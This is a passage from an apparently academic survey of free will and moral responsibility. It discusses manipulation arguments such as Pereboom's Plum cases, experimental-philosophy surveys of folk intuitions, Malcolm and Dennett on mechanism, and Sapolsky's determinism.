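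This is a good reply to anyone who argues that if Ines's upbringing caused her to sign, she did not cause the signing herself. It is a weaker reply to Strawson, who can agree with all of it. He never says that actions have only one cause, and he also thinks that nobody could author herself. He claims that self-authorship would be required for the kind of responsibility that could make it just to torment some people in hell and reward others in heaven.

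The dispute is therefore about (ii), and it depends heavily on what the person is supposed to deserve. Plausibly, nobody could deserve endless torment for acting on a character she did not create. It is much less obvious that Ines must have created her own character for her colleague to be justly angry if she fails to turn up on Saturday. Strawson would say the anger may be natural and useful but isn't ultimately fair. Someone who rejects (ii) will say it is fair because Ines understood the promise and could have been moved by it. The Basic Argument does not settle who is right about this milder kind of blame, so incompatibilists still need cases like Plum's.

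### Looking for a difference

Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, sorted the replies to such cases into two kinds. Those who take a soft line agree that the manipulated agent is not responsible, but argue that he differs from ordinary people. Those who take a hard line say that he is responsible.

The most obvious difference is that the neuroscientists wanted White dead and used Plum to kill her. Vihvelin puts the point as a dilemma. If being a tool excuses Plum, ordinary people don't have that excuse, because nobody is using them. If it doesn't excuse him, our impression that he is blameless is not evidence that he is, because it comes from seeing him as a tool.

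However, an agent's values can be changed without anyone using the agent as a tool. Mele describes Sally, one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a killer who deliberately hardened himself over many years. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour she has never liked, finds that the wish fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. The same thing could happen to Natalie, an equally kind woman, because of an electromagnetic storm over her house. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Natalie too, although nobody intended to change her.

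Neither Sally nor Natalie changed through her own thinking. If Sally had gradually become cruel by indulging small cruelties, or because somebody had argued her into it, she would have had chances to notice and resist. Strictly, her case is not bypassing as defined earlier, since her thoughts and desires do produce the murder, although her new values came from outside her thinking. But many compatibilists extend the word to cover such cases, and hold that a person who acquires values in this way is not responsible, or is less responsible, for acting on them. Determinism does not imply that anyone acquires values in this way. Most of us acquire ours by living with other people, arguing with them and changing our minds.

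This seems right about Sally, and it helps with Plum in Case 1, but it doesn't help with Ernie, because Diana had finished before he had any values for her to go around. Compatibilists who rely on this difference often take a hard line about Ernie, and they can do so consistently.

Turyn's own proposal compares abilities to dispositions. Foam packed around a glass masks its fragility, and abilities can be masked too. A paramedic handcuffed to a streetlight still has the ability to insert a breathing tube, but nobody would blame him for failing to reach the patient. Turyn argues that the button masks Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons. Plum still reaches a decision, as a swimmer caught in a current may travel the route he would have swum, but his own ability contributes less to the result. Determinism masks nothing, since otherwise every glass that survived a fall in a deterministic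 world would have had its fragility masked. The inference from Case 1 to Case 2 therefore fails, and Turyn accepts that Plum is responsible in the case where neuroscientists programmed him at birth.

Pereboom answers such replies by pointing out that sudden outside influences affect us constantly. People behave badly after hearing that their team has lost and more generously after good news, and a disgusting smell can make them judge others more harshly. We don't usually say that such influences destroy agency, or that the reasoning that follows is no longer the person's own. Turyn replies that the sports fan, unlike Plum, could have foreseen his temper and taken precautions, and that the fan may also be somewhat less to blame. That is reasonable, but if an unforeseeable mood pushed someone towards selfishness as strongly as the button pushed Plum, Turyn's account would excuse that person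 as much as it excuses Plum, and many people will not want to excuse them completely.

Opponents of the soft line also expect that whenever a compatibilist names a condition that Plum fails to meet, they can describe a new Plum who meets it. But some conditions are harder to add to a manipulated agent. If responsibility requires values that grew out of the agent's own experience and reflection, an agent who meets that requirement is no longer much like Sally.

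### Accepting that Plum is responsible

Frankfurt takes the hardest line. He holds that how freely a person acts does not depend on what produced the conditions that led to her choice, so it makes no difference that neuroscientists produced them.

McKenna's more careful version runs Pereboom's reasoning in reverse, starting with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. McKenna argues that someone undecided about free will has no decisive reason to call this Plum blameless, and should leave the question open. If nothing important changes between neighbouring cases, as Pereboom insists, she should also leave it open in Case 1. Plum may seem obviously blameless there only because the case is so strange, since our habits of blame developed in a world without remote control of brains. McKenna adds that real people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling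 it, as some new parents and religious converts report, and we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards.

Pereboom replies that open-minded people should give the manipulation cases some weight. He thinks that most newcomers assume wrongdoers deserve blame, and that the idea of determinism alone shakes this assumption less than it should. In his view, manipulation makes it easy to see that an action has causes beyond the agent's control, which is easy to miss in ordinary cases. But he concedes that the argument cannot compel anyone, and that a compatibilist whose intuitions differ from his is not irrational. This is a fair assessment. Someone who feels strongly that Plum is blameless, and sees no difference between manipulation and ordinary causation, has a reason to give up compatibilism, while someone whose feeling about Plum is weak can reasonably keep it.

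Hard-liners can also accept part of the feeling. In McKenna's view, victims of sudden manipulation may be fully responsible for what they do next but responsible for fewer things than other people, because they did nothing to form their character. Chuck is to blame for murder and for having worked to become a man who enjoys it, while Sally is to blame only for the murder. Others hold that manipulated agents are less to blame for what they do. Patrick Todd has argued that even this concession is dangerous, because if manipulation reduces Ernie's blame, and Ernie does not differ from ordinary determined people, then determinism reduces everyone's blame. Some compatibilists reply that they could accept this, since people would still be to blame to some degree.

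Pereboom's explanation faces a further difficulty. Suppose Paru is as kind as Sally was and undergoes the same treatment overnight, but in a world where some events are left to chance. She dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Until she decides, she might choose to kill either of them, or she might faint. She kills Peter. If Paru is not to blame, causal determination cannot be the reason, because nothing determined her choice. It then seems likely that manipulation, not determinism, excuses Sally too. A free-will sceptic can welcome this result and say that neither chance nor necessity gives anyone the control that blame requires. But libertarians, who think people are free when their choices are undetermined, cannot easily use Sally's case against compatibilists if Paru's case counts equally against their own view. De Marco and Cyr point out that nobody has yet produced a convincing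 case of this kind with a designer such as Diana, so Ernie's case is still a special problem for compatibilists.

### What lowers people's judgements of responsibility

Much of this dispute depends on why manipulated agents seem blameless, and psychologists can test that. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, each with 480 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read one of six short stories about a chain of events ending in a death. In one, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over the table, killing a man named Cedric. In another, a pigeon drops a nut, and the businessman overturns the table because he would rather kill someone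 than be scalded.

Participants then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each character caused the death, was morally responsible for it, acted of his own free will and deserved blame. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four answers. Between experiments, they changed one feature of the first character to see which features made people hold the second less responsible. It made no significant difference whether the first character was human, dropped the nut on purpose, or foresaw that the businessman would jump up, but other features did matter. The table gives the average ratings for the second character when he intended the death.

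| What the first character does | Rating of the second character without this feature | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to make the second character act, and does not merely foresee it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Brings it about by interfering directly with the second character's mind, for example with a drug | 5.42 | 3.63 |
| All of these together, compared with an animal, object or robot that intends nothing | 5.74 | 3.52 |

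Only direct interference with the mind brought the average responsibility rating below the midpoint of 4, meaning that people on the whole denied that the manipulated person was responsible. Such interference lowered free will ratings even more, from 5.23 to 2.78.

Murray and Lombrozo also checked whether people simply divide responsibility among everyone involved. To some extent they do, since in three experiments the manipulator received lower ratings when his victim intended more. But only the two experiments that involved drugs or similar means showed the manipulator lowering his victim's ratings by more than the victim lowered his.

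They conclude that the manipulation argument's two premises cannot both hold. People think manipulation removes responsibility when it works directly on the victim's mind, but determinism involves nothing like that. Manipulation that works through the victim's ordinary reasoning does resemble determinism, but people still hold the victim responsible.

This is good evidence against the argument in Case 1, where the neuroscientists also act directly on Plum's brain. It is less helpful about Ernie, whose mind nobody interferes with once he has one, because none of the six stories involves a designer. The stories also describe single chains of events, not a deterministic universe. And a sceptic can answer that people are wrong to think ordinary causes leave responsibility intact, which is what Pereboom wants to persuade them of. Still, he needs readers to share his reaction to Case 1 because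 Plum is determined, and the experiments suggest that most people are reacting to the interference instead.

Earlier studies, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise, fit this fairly well. Feltz (2013) gave people Pereboom's four cases and found that most judged Plum's freedom and blame differently in each, though Pereboom sees no difference between them. He also found that a brain tumour excused Plum significantly less than a manipulator with intentions did. Sripada (2012) found signs that manipulation matters partly because people think the resulting action does not reflect who the victim really is, which is close to what Frankfurt and Watson had in mind. When the story has determinism but no manipulator, most people still assign blame. Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* cites a study in which 83% blamed a bank robber whose crime a supercomputer had predicted before his birth.

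### Deserving blame and being an agent

Pereboom's argument is only about basic desert. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that, on his account, such desert depends neither on the good that blame might do nor on rules that people would agree to. Pereboom denies that we have the control basic desert would require, and that chance in our decisions would give us that control.

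Pereboom keeps much of the rest of morality. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, he and Caruso defend the forward-looking parts of our practice, such as helping wrongdoers become better people and repairing relationships. If Ines misses the Saturday shift, her colleague may still tell her how it affected him and ask her to make it up to him. On their view, he would be wrong only if he thought she deserved to feel bad even if that did no good.

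Pereboom grants that if determinism rules out acting otherwise, it would be unfair to tell Ines that she ought to have worked last Saturday, since she could not have met that demand. He thinks we can still say that she ought to keep such promises in future, meaning that it would be good if she did and that we recommend it. Many people will feel that this leaves something out, because when someone breaks a promise, we usually think that she owed it to us to keep it, not only that it would have been better if she had.

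None of this implies that Ines is not an agent, and Pereboom does not think it does. He designed Case 1 to preserve Plum's agency, and says that the button does not remove it any more than a disgusting smell would. Plum weighs what he stands to gain, decides, and carries out the plan. If he did not, a compatibilist could say that he is blameless because he did not act, and the comparison with ordinary people would fail.

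Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when someone manipulates Plum directly, what happens in him no longer counts as an exercise of his intentional agency. This may go too far for a single press of a button. But if it is right, Plum in Case 1 differs in this respect from the ordinary Plum in Case 4, with whom nobody is interfering. The manipulation argument therefore cannot show that ordinary people are not agents, because either the manipulated Plum is an agent too, or he isn't and they differ from him.

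## Decisions explained by neurons: do physical causes push reasons aside?

Nobody interfered with Ines's brain when she signed the contract. But a neuroscientist with perfect instruments might trace the movement of her pen back through her hand, the nerves in her arm and the cells of her brain, finding a physical cause at every step and never mentioning her sister. If that account is complete, her reasons seem to have played no part in causing her to sign.

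This worry comes from mechanism, so it would remain even if some events in Ines's brain happened by chance. In one way it goes further than the cogwheel objection, because it challenges step (1), which says that an agent's motivations cause its actions. If nerve cells do all the causing, step (1) is false, and Ines's wish to live near her sister has no effect on what she does.

### A hat on the roof

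The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder because he wants it back. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968) asked whether that explanation could still be true if a theory of the nervous system explained every movement the man made on the ladder. The theory's laws would link states of the nervous system to movements of the body, without mentioning desires or purposes.

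Experiments could refute laws like these. Malcolm thought that no experiment could refute the everyday principle behind the first explanation. Suppose a man wants his hat, believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, and has nothing to put him off, such as a fear of heights. If he still stays on the ground, we conclude that he does not really want the hat. The most a theory of the brain could show is that the principle applies to nobody, because nobody wants anything. Malcolm argued that a complete theory would show exactly that, and the heart of his argument goes like this:

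- The man's neural states were enough to produce his movements on the ladder.
- So he would have moved in the same way even if he had not wanted his hat.
- A desire causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
- So his desire for the hat did not cause him to climb.

Malcolm illustrated the conclusion with a man who turns a doorknob. The door opens, but only because a hidden electric device happened to open it at that moment, so the man did not open the door. If a second device turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. He can still insist that he moved his hand. But the neural theory explains the motion of his hand without mentioning his intention, so Malcolm thought we could no longer properly say that he moved it.

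But the electric devices differ from the man's nerves. Each device made pointless something he did that would normally have worked, such as turning a knob to open a door. Malcolm saw that nothing comparable happens with the hand, because a person does not move her hand by first doing something else. The devices compete with the man because they are separate from him, but his nerves are part of him, so it is much less clear that they compete with him.

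Malcolm also thought that nobody could consistently assert mechanism. To assert something is to utter words intentionally, so if mechanism rules out intentions, anyone who asserts it is a counterexample. A man who says he is unconscious also refutes himself, but other people can truly say it of him, whereas Malcolm thought nobody could truly assert mechanism. He admitted that this did not show mechanism to be false. His argument also depends on the claim that neural causes exclude reasons, and in a postscript he said he was "not entirely convinced" of that. He hoped his paper would provoke someone to defend the opposite view convincingly.

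### Would he have climbed without wanting the hat?

Malcolm wrongly infers that the man would have climbed even if he had not wanted his hat. When a pan of water boils, the lid rattles. A physicist could explain every rattle by describing the molecules that strike the lid, without mentioning boiling. It does not follow that the lid would have rattled if the water had not been boiling, because the molecules would then have moved differently. Similarly, if the man had not wanted his hat, his brain would have been in a different state, and he would probably have stayed on the ground.

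Malcolm considered several replies of this kind. One is that an intention is a state of the brain. He thought it meaningless to ask where in the brain an intention is, and hopeless to explain how having an intention could be the same property as being in a certain neural state. Another is that the neural state causes both the intention and the movement, while the intention does nothing. Malcolm objected that people might then always do the opposite of what they intended, which makes no sense.

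The comparison with boiling can work even if the man's desire is not identical to anything in his brain. It needs the assumption that his desire could not have been different unless something in his brain had been different too, but that assumption alone doesn't show that the desire causes what he does. If a barometer had not fallen this morning, the air pressure would have been different and this afternoon's storm would not have come, yet barometers do not cause storms. Likewise, the man's desire might only be a sign of what his brain is about to do.

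There is good reason to think that a man's desire for his hat is more than a sign that he will climb up to get it. A barometer's needle is only a sign of a storm, which will come even if someone holds the needle still. But nobody could remove the man's desire and leave in place everything in his brain that steers him towards the hat. If the hat blew down while he was halfway up, he would stop climbing, and whatever makes that true of him is a large part of what we mean when we say he wants his hat.

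If the nerve cells are already enough to cause the action, it is unclear how the desire can also contribute. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this puzzle into what he called the exclusion argument. Nahmias (2006) points out in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* that the argument does not need determinism. It is a serious argument, but the cogwheel objector can hardly rely on it. If the man's desire has no effect because his cells already cause the action, then the last cogwheel seems to have no effect either, because its atoms already move the hands. We can then no longer say that the wheel moves the hands, and the comparison with Ines loses its point.

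### The man who could not say "father"

Dennett answered Malcolm in 1973 in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, which calls mechanism "a prior and more vexing threat" to responsibility than determinism is. He thought that fashions in physics change, but that mechanistic explanation had already reached deep into the human body and would not go away.

He imagined a man who seems normal except that he never says the word "father", and is surprised by this himself. A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, while a neighbour suspects that he has bet someone he can go a year without saying it. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of his brain, and both explanations fail. Such cases can make it seem that a physical cause always rules out a reason.

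Dennett thought the lesion displaces other explanations because the account of how it works is so short. One small injury blocks one word, and the man's beliefs and wishes play no part. But suppose a physiologist gave us twenty volumes describing how the man's brain controls all his behaviour. They would have to cover his memories, his response to an insult, and his ability to keep a bet. We could not infer from these volumes that he has no reasons, because much of what they described would be his reasoning.

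We also tend to look for physical causes only when something has gone wrong. In Dennett's example, someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 for 18 times 6, and we do the sum and say yes. If we learn that its designer is no mathematician, we ask for the blueprints, and if its owner has just dropped it, we may have to open it up. We then stop assuming that the calculator works properly, though it still might. If its circuits guarantee that it will display 108, the answer is no less correct. Likewise, a full account of Ines's brain might explain why she had to sign but leave open whether signing was sensible.

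Dennett described three stances we can take towards a system. We can predict what it will do from its physical state, from its design, or from what would be reasonable given what it believes and wants. Only the last of these, the intentional stance, explains what a system does by showing that it is reasonable. A man's belief that a gun is loaded may give him a heart attack or lead him to throw himself to the floor. The belief explains either event, but it makes only the second reasonable.

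Dennett argued that reasons and causes need not be rivals, because arguing is one of the ways we affect chains of causes. Ines's manager might have talked her out of leaving by offering her better hours. The sound of his voice would have affected her ears and then her brain, changing the causes of her decision. If he had crept up behind her and shouted "Flinch, please!", she would have flinched because of the noise, not because he asked. Dennett held that responsibility depends on whether influences reach a person as information or bypass their reasoning, as the noise would have.

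He was sceptical about how much a short cut could achieve. Suppose a surgeon gives Tom, an only child, the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland, and someone asks him the brother's name. If Tom is still rational, he finds that he can remember no name and no face, and the belief disappears. If he insists that he is an only child and also has a brother, the surgeon has destroyed his reason. A surgeon could perhaps install a whole false childhood, and then Tom might believe in his brother for years. Even then, the belief would last only as long as it fitted his other beliefs, so reasons could still overturn it.

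Dennett agreed with Malcolm that we could not give up explaining ourselves by reasons, since we would need a reason to do so. He denied that this makes human beings an exception to mechanism, because an explanation by reasons and a mechanistic explanation can both be true of the same event.

His case for this is strong, but it has one gap. He said that a stance succeeds if it predicts well, whether or not the object "really has beliefs, intentions, and so forth". We can predict a chess computer's moves by asking what it wants to do, though some people will doubt that it wants anything. Someone may likewise accept that it is useful to describe Ines as acting on her reasons, and still fear that those reasons have no effect. The comparison with boiling addresses that fear more directly, because boiling is not just a convenient way of talking about water.

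### Jeremy and the supercomputer

Malcolm noticed that when we think of sounds as produced by nerves, they stop seeming like speech. He could not tell whether this impression was justified or came from "some misleading analogy". Philosophers have since tried to find out how common such impressions are and what prompts them.

The first surveys were about determinism. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, told students who had not studied free will about a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall's birth, it deduces that he will rob a certain bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. Most students thought the story impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose it was true. On that supposition, 76% said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Other students read instead that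 he saved a child from a fire or went jogging, and 68% and 79% respectively said he did so freely.

Cova and Kitano (2014), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, describe two further scenarios. In one, genes and environment completely cause people's values. Twins grow up in different families. Fred, whose family prizes money, finds a wallet and keeps it, while Barney, whose family prizes honesty, finds one and returns it. Of 34 participants, 76% said both acted freely. In the other scenario, a universe keeps restarting from the same conditions, and a woman named Jill steals a necklace every time. Here 66% said she acted freely.

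Across the three scenarios, between two thirds and four fifths of participants judged that such people act freely and are responsible. The groups were small, with about twenty students for each of the Jeremy figures, but the results were consistent. They conflict with the claim by several philosophers that ordinary people start out as incompatibilists.

Among the students, 67% thought Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 38% thought he could have chosen not to save the child. Many people apparently call a rescue free even when they think the rescuer could not have chosen otherwise, as Wolf would have expected.

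### The planet Erta

A minority in each survey denied that the people were free. Nahmias suspected that something other than determinism troubled them. He thought people worry when a description of decisions leaves out thinking, as many presentations of determinism do.

To test the idea, he described a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like us but have far more advanced science. Some participants read that Ertan neuroscientists had found every decision to be "completely caused by the particular chemical reactions and neurological processes occurring in their brain", and that genes and physical environment had completely caused these processes. Others read that Ertan psychologists had found every decision to be "completely caused by the particular thoughts, desires, and plans they have", and that genes and upbringing had caused these.

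| What completely causes the Ertans' decisions | Participants who said Ertans can act of their own free will | Participants who said they deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions and processes in the brain | 18% (4 of 22) | 19% (4 of 21) |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% (18 of 25) | 77% (17 of 22) |

Determinism is true in both versions of the Erta story, so it cannot explain the difference. But the sample was only 49 Georgia State University students, who had taken no college philosophy course and had correctly answered questions testing whether they understood the story. Roughly a third of those who read the version about brains failed this check, and 75% of them said that the Ertans were free. They often explained that the Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes cannot explain everything we do. Including them would roughly double the figure of 18%,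 which would narrow the gap without closing it. The versions also differed in a detail unrelated to neurons, since one mentioned "upbringing" and the other "physical environment", which may sound less human.

Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran repeated the contrast in 2007, and Cova and Kitano report that the result held with 1,124 undergraduates. The sample size is no longer a concern, but how to interpret the result is still in doubt. Nahmias himself mentioned the rival reading that the brain story makes people take determinism seriously, while the story about thoughts lets them tacitly assume that the Ertans choose their thoughts freely.

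If Dennett is right, both descriptions could be true of the same Ertans, because their neuroscientists and psychologists could be studying the same decisions. Whether the Ertans are free cannot depend on which scientist describes them. So if both groups of participants were judging the same kind of creature, one group was wrong, and we cannot find out which by counting answers.

### Universe A

The most influential evidence on the other side comes from Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*. They described a Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and a Universe B, in which earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Over 90% of their participants, students at the University of Utah, thought our universe was more like B. They then asked different groups different questions about Universe A. The table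 gives the share who said that a person there is, or could be, fully morally responsible.

| Question about Universe A | Yes |
|---|---|
| Can anyone be fully responsible for their actions? | 14% |
| Mark cheats on his taxes | 23% |
| Bill stabs his wife and children to death to be with his secretary | 50% |
| Bill stalks and rapes a stranger | 64% |
| Bill burns down his house with his wife and three children inside, for the same reason | 72% |

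Nichols and Knobe suggested that most people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, and that anger at a particular crime overrides it. The evidence does not support this explanation well. Few people can have been angry with Jeremy for going jogging, yet 79% thought he did so freely. According to Cova and Kitano, the only published attempt to replicate the comparison between tax fraud and rape failed twice. Like healthy people, twelve patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotion mostly held the arsonist and the bank robber responsible.

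The reaction to the general question is more robust. Researchers found it again among 231 students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia. Nahmias suspected that the wording influenced the answers. Participants read that in Universe B "each human decision does not have to happen the way it does", which suggests that in Universe A every decision has to happen whatever the past was. Determinism implies only that a decision has to happen given the past, and the past could have been different. The complaint is fair, although Nichols and Knobe did include the words "given the past". A philosopher who finds the consequence argument convincing will also say that having to happen given the past is enough to threaten free will.

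### Misunderstanding determinism in opposite directions

Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed that many apparent incompatibilists confuse determinism with bypassing, the idea that people's mental states play no part in what they do. They gave 249 people stories about Universe A or the repeating universe, and asked what the stories implied and whether the people in them were free. Those who denied freedom were much more likely to think that the characters' mental states were bypassed. People made this mistake more often about Universe A than about the repeating universe, and more often when the questions were general than when the stories were about particular people.

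This fits the figures better than the appeal to anger does, but it leaves open which belief came first. One person may think that Jill's desires make no difference and conclude that she isn't free. Another may decide that she isn't free because the past settled everything, and then express that thought by agreeing that her desires make no difference. The second person describes determinism poorly but has not misunderstood it.

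De Brigard and his colleagues had already raised a different objection, using the case of Dennis, who punches a passing jogger because an illness makes him uncontrollably aggressive. Participants rated his responsibility at 3.8 out of 7 whether the illness was described as "psychological" or "neurological". Cova and Kitano reply that both illnesses cause Dennis's behavior regardless of his reasons. If so, people care whether an action comes from someone's reasons, and describing its cause as psychological or neurological matters only when it affects their judgment about that.

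People can also misunderstand in the other direction. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols argued in 2017 that many participants read their own belief that human choices are open into a story that rules it out, and so never judge a determined agent. Nadelhoffer, who had helped write the original 2005 survey, tested this with Rose and other colleagues in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020). They gave 1,296 people the stories of the supercomputer and the repeating universe. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "There was at least a slight chance that Jeremy would not rob the bank". Anyone who agrees with that has not accepted that the computer is always right. Such errors were common among people who judged Jeremy free and responsible, and the researchers concluded that the two stories are not reliable evidence that most people are compatibilists.

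Some of their other statements are weaker tests. A participant who agrees that Jeremy "has the ability to change his mind" may mean that he has a working capacity to reconsider, which a compatibilist can also accept. But the statement about a slight chance is hard to interpret in a compatibilist way.

Participants may also think that much in nature is open, not just human choice. Nahmias asked 99 students whether everything would happen the same way if the universe started again from the same conditions with the same laws. Only 42 thought a particular lightning bolt would strike the same tree, and 36 thought a woman would order the same ice cream. Just nine thought the lightning would be the same but the human choices would not. So most of those who doubted that the choices would be repeated were not giving human beings a special exemption from causes.

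Another way to prevent such mistakes is to spell out what determinism means. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves did this in three preregistered studies, reported in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*. They emphasised that an agent in a determined world could have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different, and participants' answers then mostly favoured incompatibilism. But when an earlier survey asked 96 people what they mean by "I could have chosen otherwise", 62% chose the option that something would have had to be different at the time, and only 35% chose the option that everything could have been the same. People seem content with the weaker ability, to choose otherwise only if something had been different, in their own lives, but not when it is presented as all that a determined agent has.

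### Surveys since 2025

The dispute continues. In a comment on the 2025 blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, researcher Sam Murray reports that he, Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis found that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. If so, some of the earlier percentages may not measure a settled opinion either way.

Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025), in *What Does "Free Will" Mean?*, asked 197 Americans about people whose behaviour was shaped by things outside their control. They were responding to Sapolsky's demand that a free action be independent of all such influences. Most participants thought that a person had free will when her preferences, genes, brain or advertising influenced what she did. This is good evidence that few people share Sapolsky's standard. It bears less on Malcolm's worry, since a brain that shapes what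 someone does may still leave room for her reasons, whereas Malcolm's theory was supposed to leave none.

Another possibility is that people's idea of free will depends on what the world turns out to be like. Andrew Latham's book *Indirect Freedom*, which the Experimental Philosophy Blog announced in January 2026, defends this view of the ordinary concept. Something like this might explain Roskies and Nichols's earlier finding that people hold determined agents responsible more readily when a story is set in our world than when it is set in an imaginary one. People who are told that their own world is determined may keep believing that people are responsible and change their idea of what responsibility requires.

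### Where the picture gets its force

Carl Ginet, one of the philosophers Nahmias quotes, compared a determined agent to a child in an amusement-park car. The car follows a track, but a child who turns its steering wheel the way the car is going may think that she is steering. The picture is vivid because the wheel is not connected to anything, but in a determined world an agent's decisions can affect what she does.

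The surveys suggest that many people find determinism threatening when it comes with a picture of this kind, though the studies by Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves suggest that some people object to determinism even without that picture. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* discusses Knobe's suggestion that people imagine a self that "transcends all the states and processes in the mind". Anyone with that idea will think a neural explanation leaves the real person out. The reply is that it would be hard to find a role for such a self if brain scans could predict a person's decisions before she knew them herself.

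None of this settles whether the threatening picture is accurate. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias rightly deny that experimental philosophers expect their results to end philosophical debates. Even if all undergraduates thought that neurons leave no room for reasons, Malcolm's inference about the man on the ladder would still be invalid. A large majority for compatibilism would not refute the consequence argument either, since most people have never considered its premises.

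The surveys create a difficulty for the cogwheel objector. Her listeners may be uneasy only because they imagine that Ines's reasons have no influence on her hand, which is not what step (1) describes. If the objector tells them that Ines signed because she missed her sister, and that missing her sister had causes too, they may no longer see Ines as a cogwheel.

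## Sapolsky's biological machines: does agency require that determinism be false?

If Ines says that she signed because she missed her sister, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky will ask why she missed her. Philosophers who defend steps (1) and (2) usually assume that such questions have answers. In his book *Determined* (2023), Sapolsky tries to supply them from brain science, genetics and psychology, and he concludes that nobody has free will. Some of his critics reply that step (2) is false. Others think step (2) could be true without making Ines any less an agent. The philosopher Helen Steward holds the more radical view that nothing, not even a spider, could act if determinism were true.

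### Tracing a choice back

Sapolsky challenges anyone who believes in free will to show him a neuron that is "a causeless cause", or a brain that produces behaviour independently of its biological past. In 2025 the philosophy journal Teorema published a symposium on his book. In his reply to critics, *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, Sapolsky (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for chocolate in an ice cream shop. He asks why she said "chocolate" when she could have asked for vanilla, robbed the shop or quacked like a duck.

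In the minutes before, she may have smelled chocolate or noticed that the vanilla looked mouldy. A miserable day would have raised her stress hormones, which make people less willing to take risks such as trying a new flavour. Over the years, her experiences have enlarged some parts of her brain and shrunk others. Her childhood and adolescence shaped the frontal cortex she would need to stick to a diet. Her genes gave her certain taste receptors, and her ancestors may have passed on a culture in which only infants have dairy. Sapolsky finds no point in this history at which she chose what sort of person to be.

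He does not deny that she can do what she wants, and he agrees that she chooses, knows roughly what will follow and acts without coercion. He thinks this matters much less than whether circumstances beyond her control have given her the intentions of a saint or a demon. So he accepts steps (1) and (2) and the half of step (5) about freedom. His view of agency is less clear. In his book he writes that we have "no shred of agency", but in the 2025 reply he writes that we make conscious choices every day.

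Much of Sapolsky's evidence shows that a factor influences behaviour, not that it determines behaviour. For example, he mentions a gene variant that raises the risk of depression, but only in people who suffered significant childhood trauma. He admits that researchers disagree strongly about whether this result holds up. Even if it does, many people with both the variant and the trauma never become depressed. Hundreds of such influences together might leave only one possible outcome, but we can't tell from these studies whether they do.

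Fischer, reviewing *Determined*, objects instead that Sapolsky never separates having causes from having causes that guarantee the result, and that he treats the absence of determinism as part of what "free will" means. This rules out compatibilism by definition, without an argument against it. On a related point, Vonasch and colleagues report in the symposium what ordinary people count as free will, and Sapolsky replies that intuitions are a poor guide, since people's intuitions about slavery depend on the century they live in. That is a good reason not to trust intuitions about slavery, but a phrase's meaning does depend on how people use it.

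Sapolsky's strongest appeal is to history. People once blamed others for having epileptic seizures, and stopped when they learned the cause. He expects us to stop blaming people for any behaviour as we learn its causes. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation, because we excuse seizures for the kind of cause they have, and ordinary reasoning and choice have causes of a different kind. Sapolsky also discusses people with epilepsy who skip their medication, drive against their doctors' advice and kill someone. He would not blame them either, since their decisions had causes too. But these drivers did make decisions, so the history of seizures doesn't support excusing them. That would take a separate argument that any kind of cause excuses what it brings about.

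Sapolsky also asks readers to imagine a university graduation where a man is collecting the rubbish. If we gave him a graduate's genes, womb, childhood and piano lessons, and gave the graduate his, Sapolsky says, they would change places. Many people will find this compelling, and it is a good reason for the graduate to be humble. But it has little to do with determinism, because the man collecting the rubbish would be just as unlucky even if the exchange only made it very likely that they would change places.

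### Does a brain have its answers in advance?

Mitchell (2025), a neuroscientist and geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, denies in *Undetermined* that what came before fixes what a person will do. He thinks Sapolsky treats the brain as a machine with preset weights, which takes in a situation and puts out an answer. He compares this to a "Justice Algorithm" that would take in a country's constitution, laws and precedents and put out the right sentence for anyone found guilty. He argues that it could not work, because how much each fact should count depends on all the others, and nobody can list in advance every combination that will arise, so we need judges. Similarly, Ines has never before had to weigh this rent against this sister and these shifts. She has to work out how much each matters, in limited time and perhaps with no right answer to find, and Mitchell thinks that doing this is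 deciding.

Mitchell adds that neurons are noisy, and that Sapolsky accepts real chance at the lowest level of physics. He argues that if the parts behave partly at random but the whole always arrives at one outcome, something at a higher level must be constraining the parts to produce it. On Sapolsky's picture, he says, "we have so much control that we end up with no choice!"

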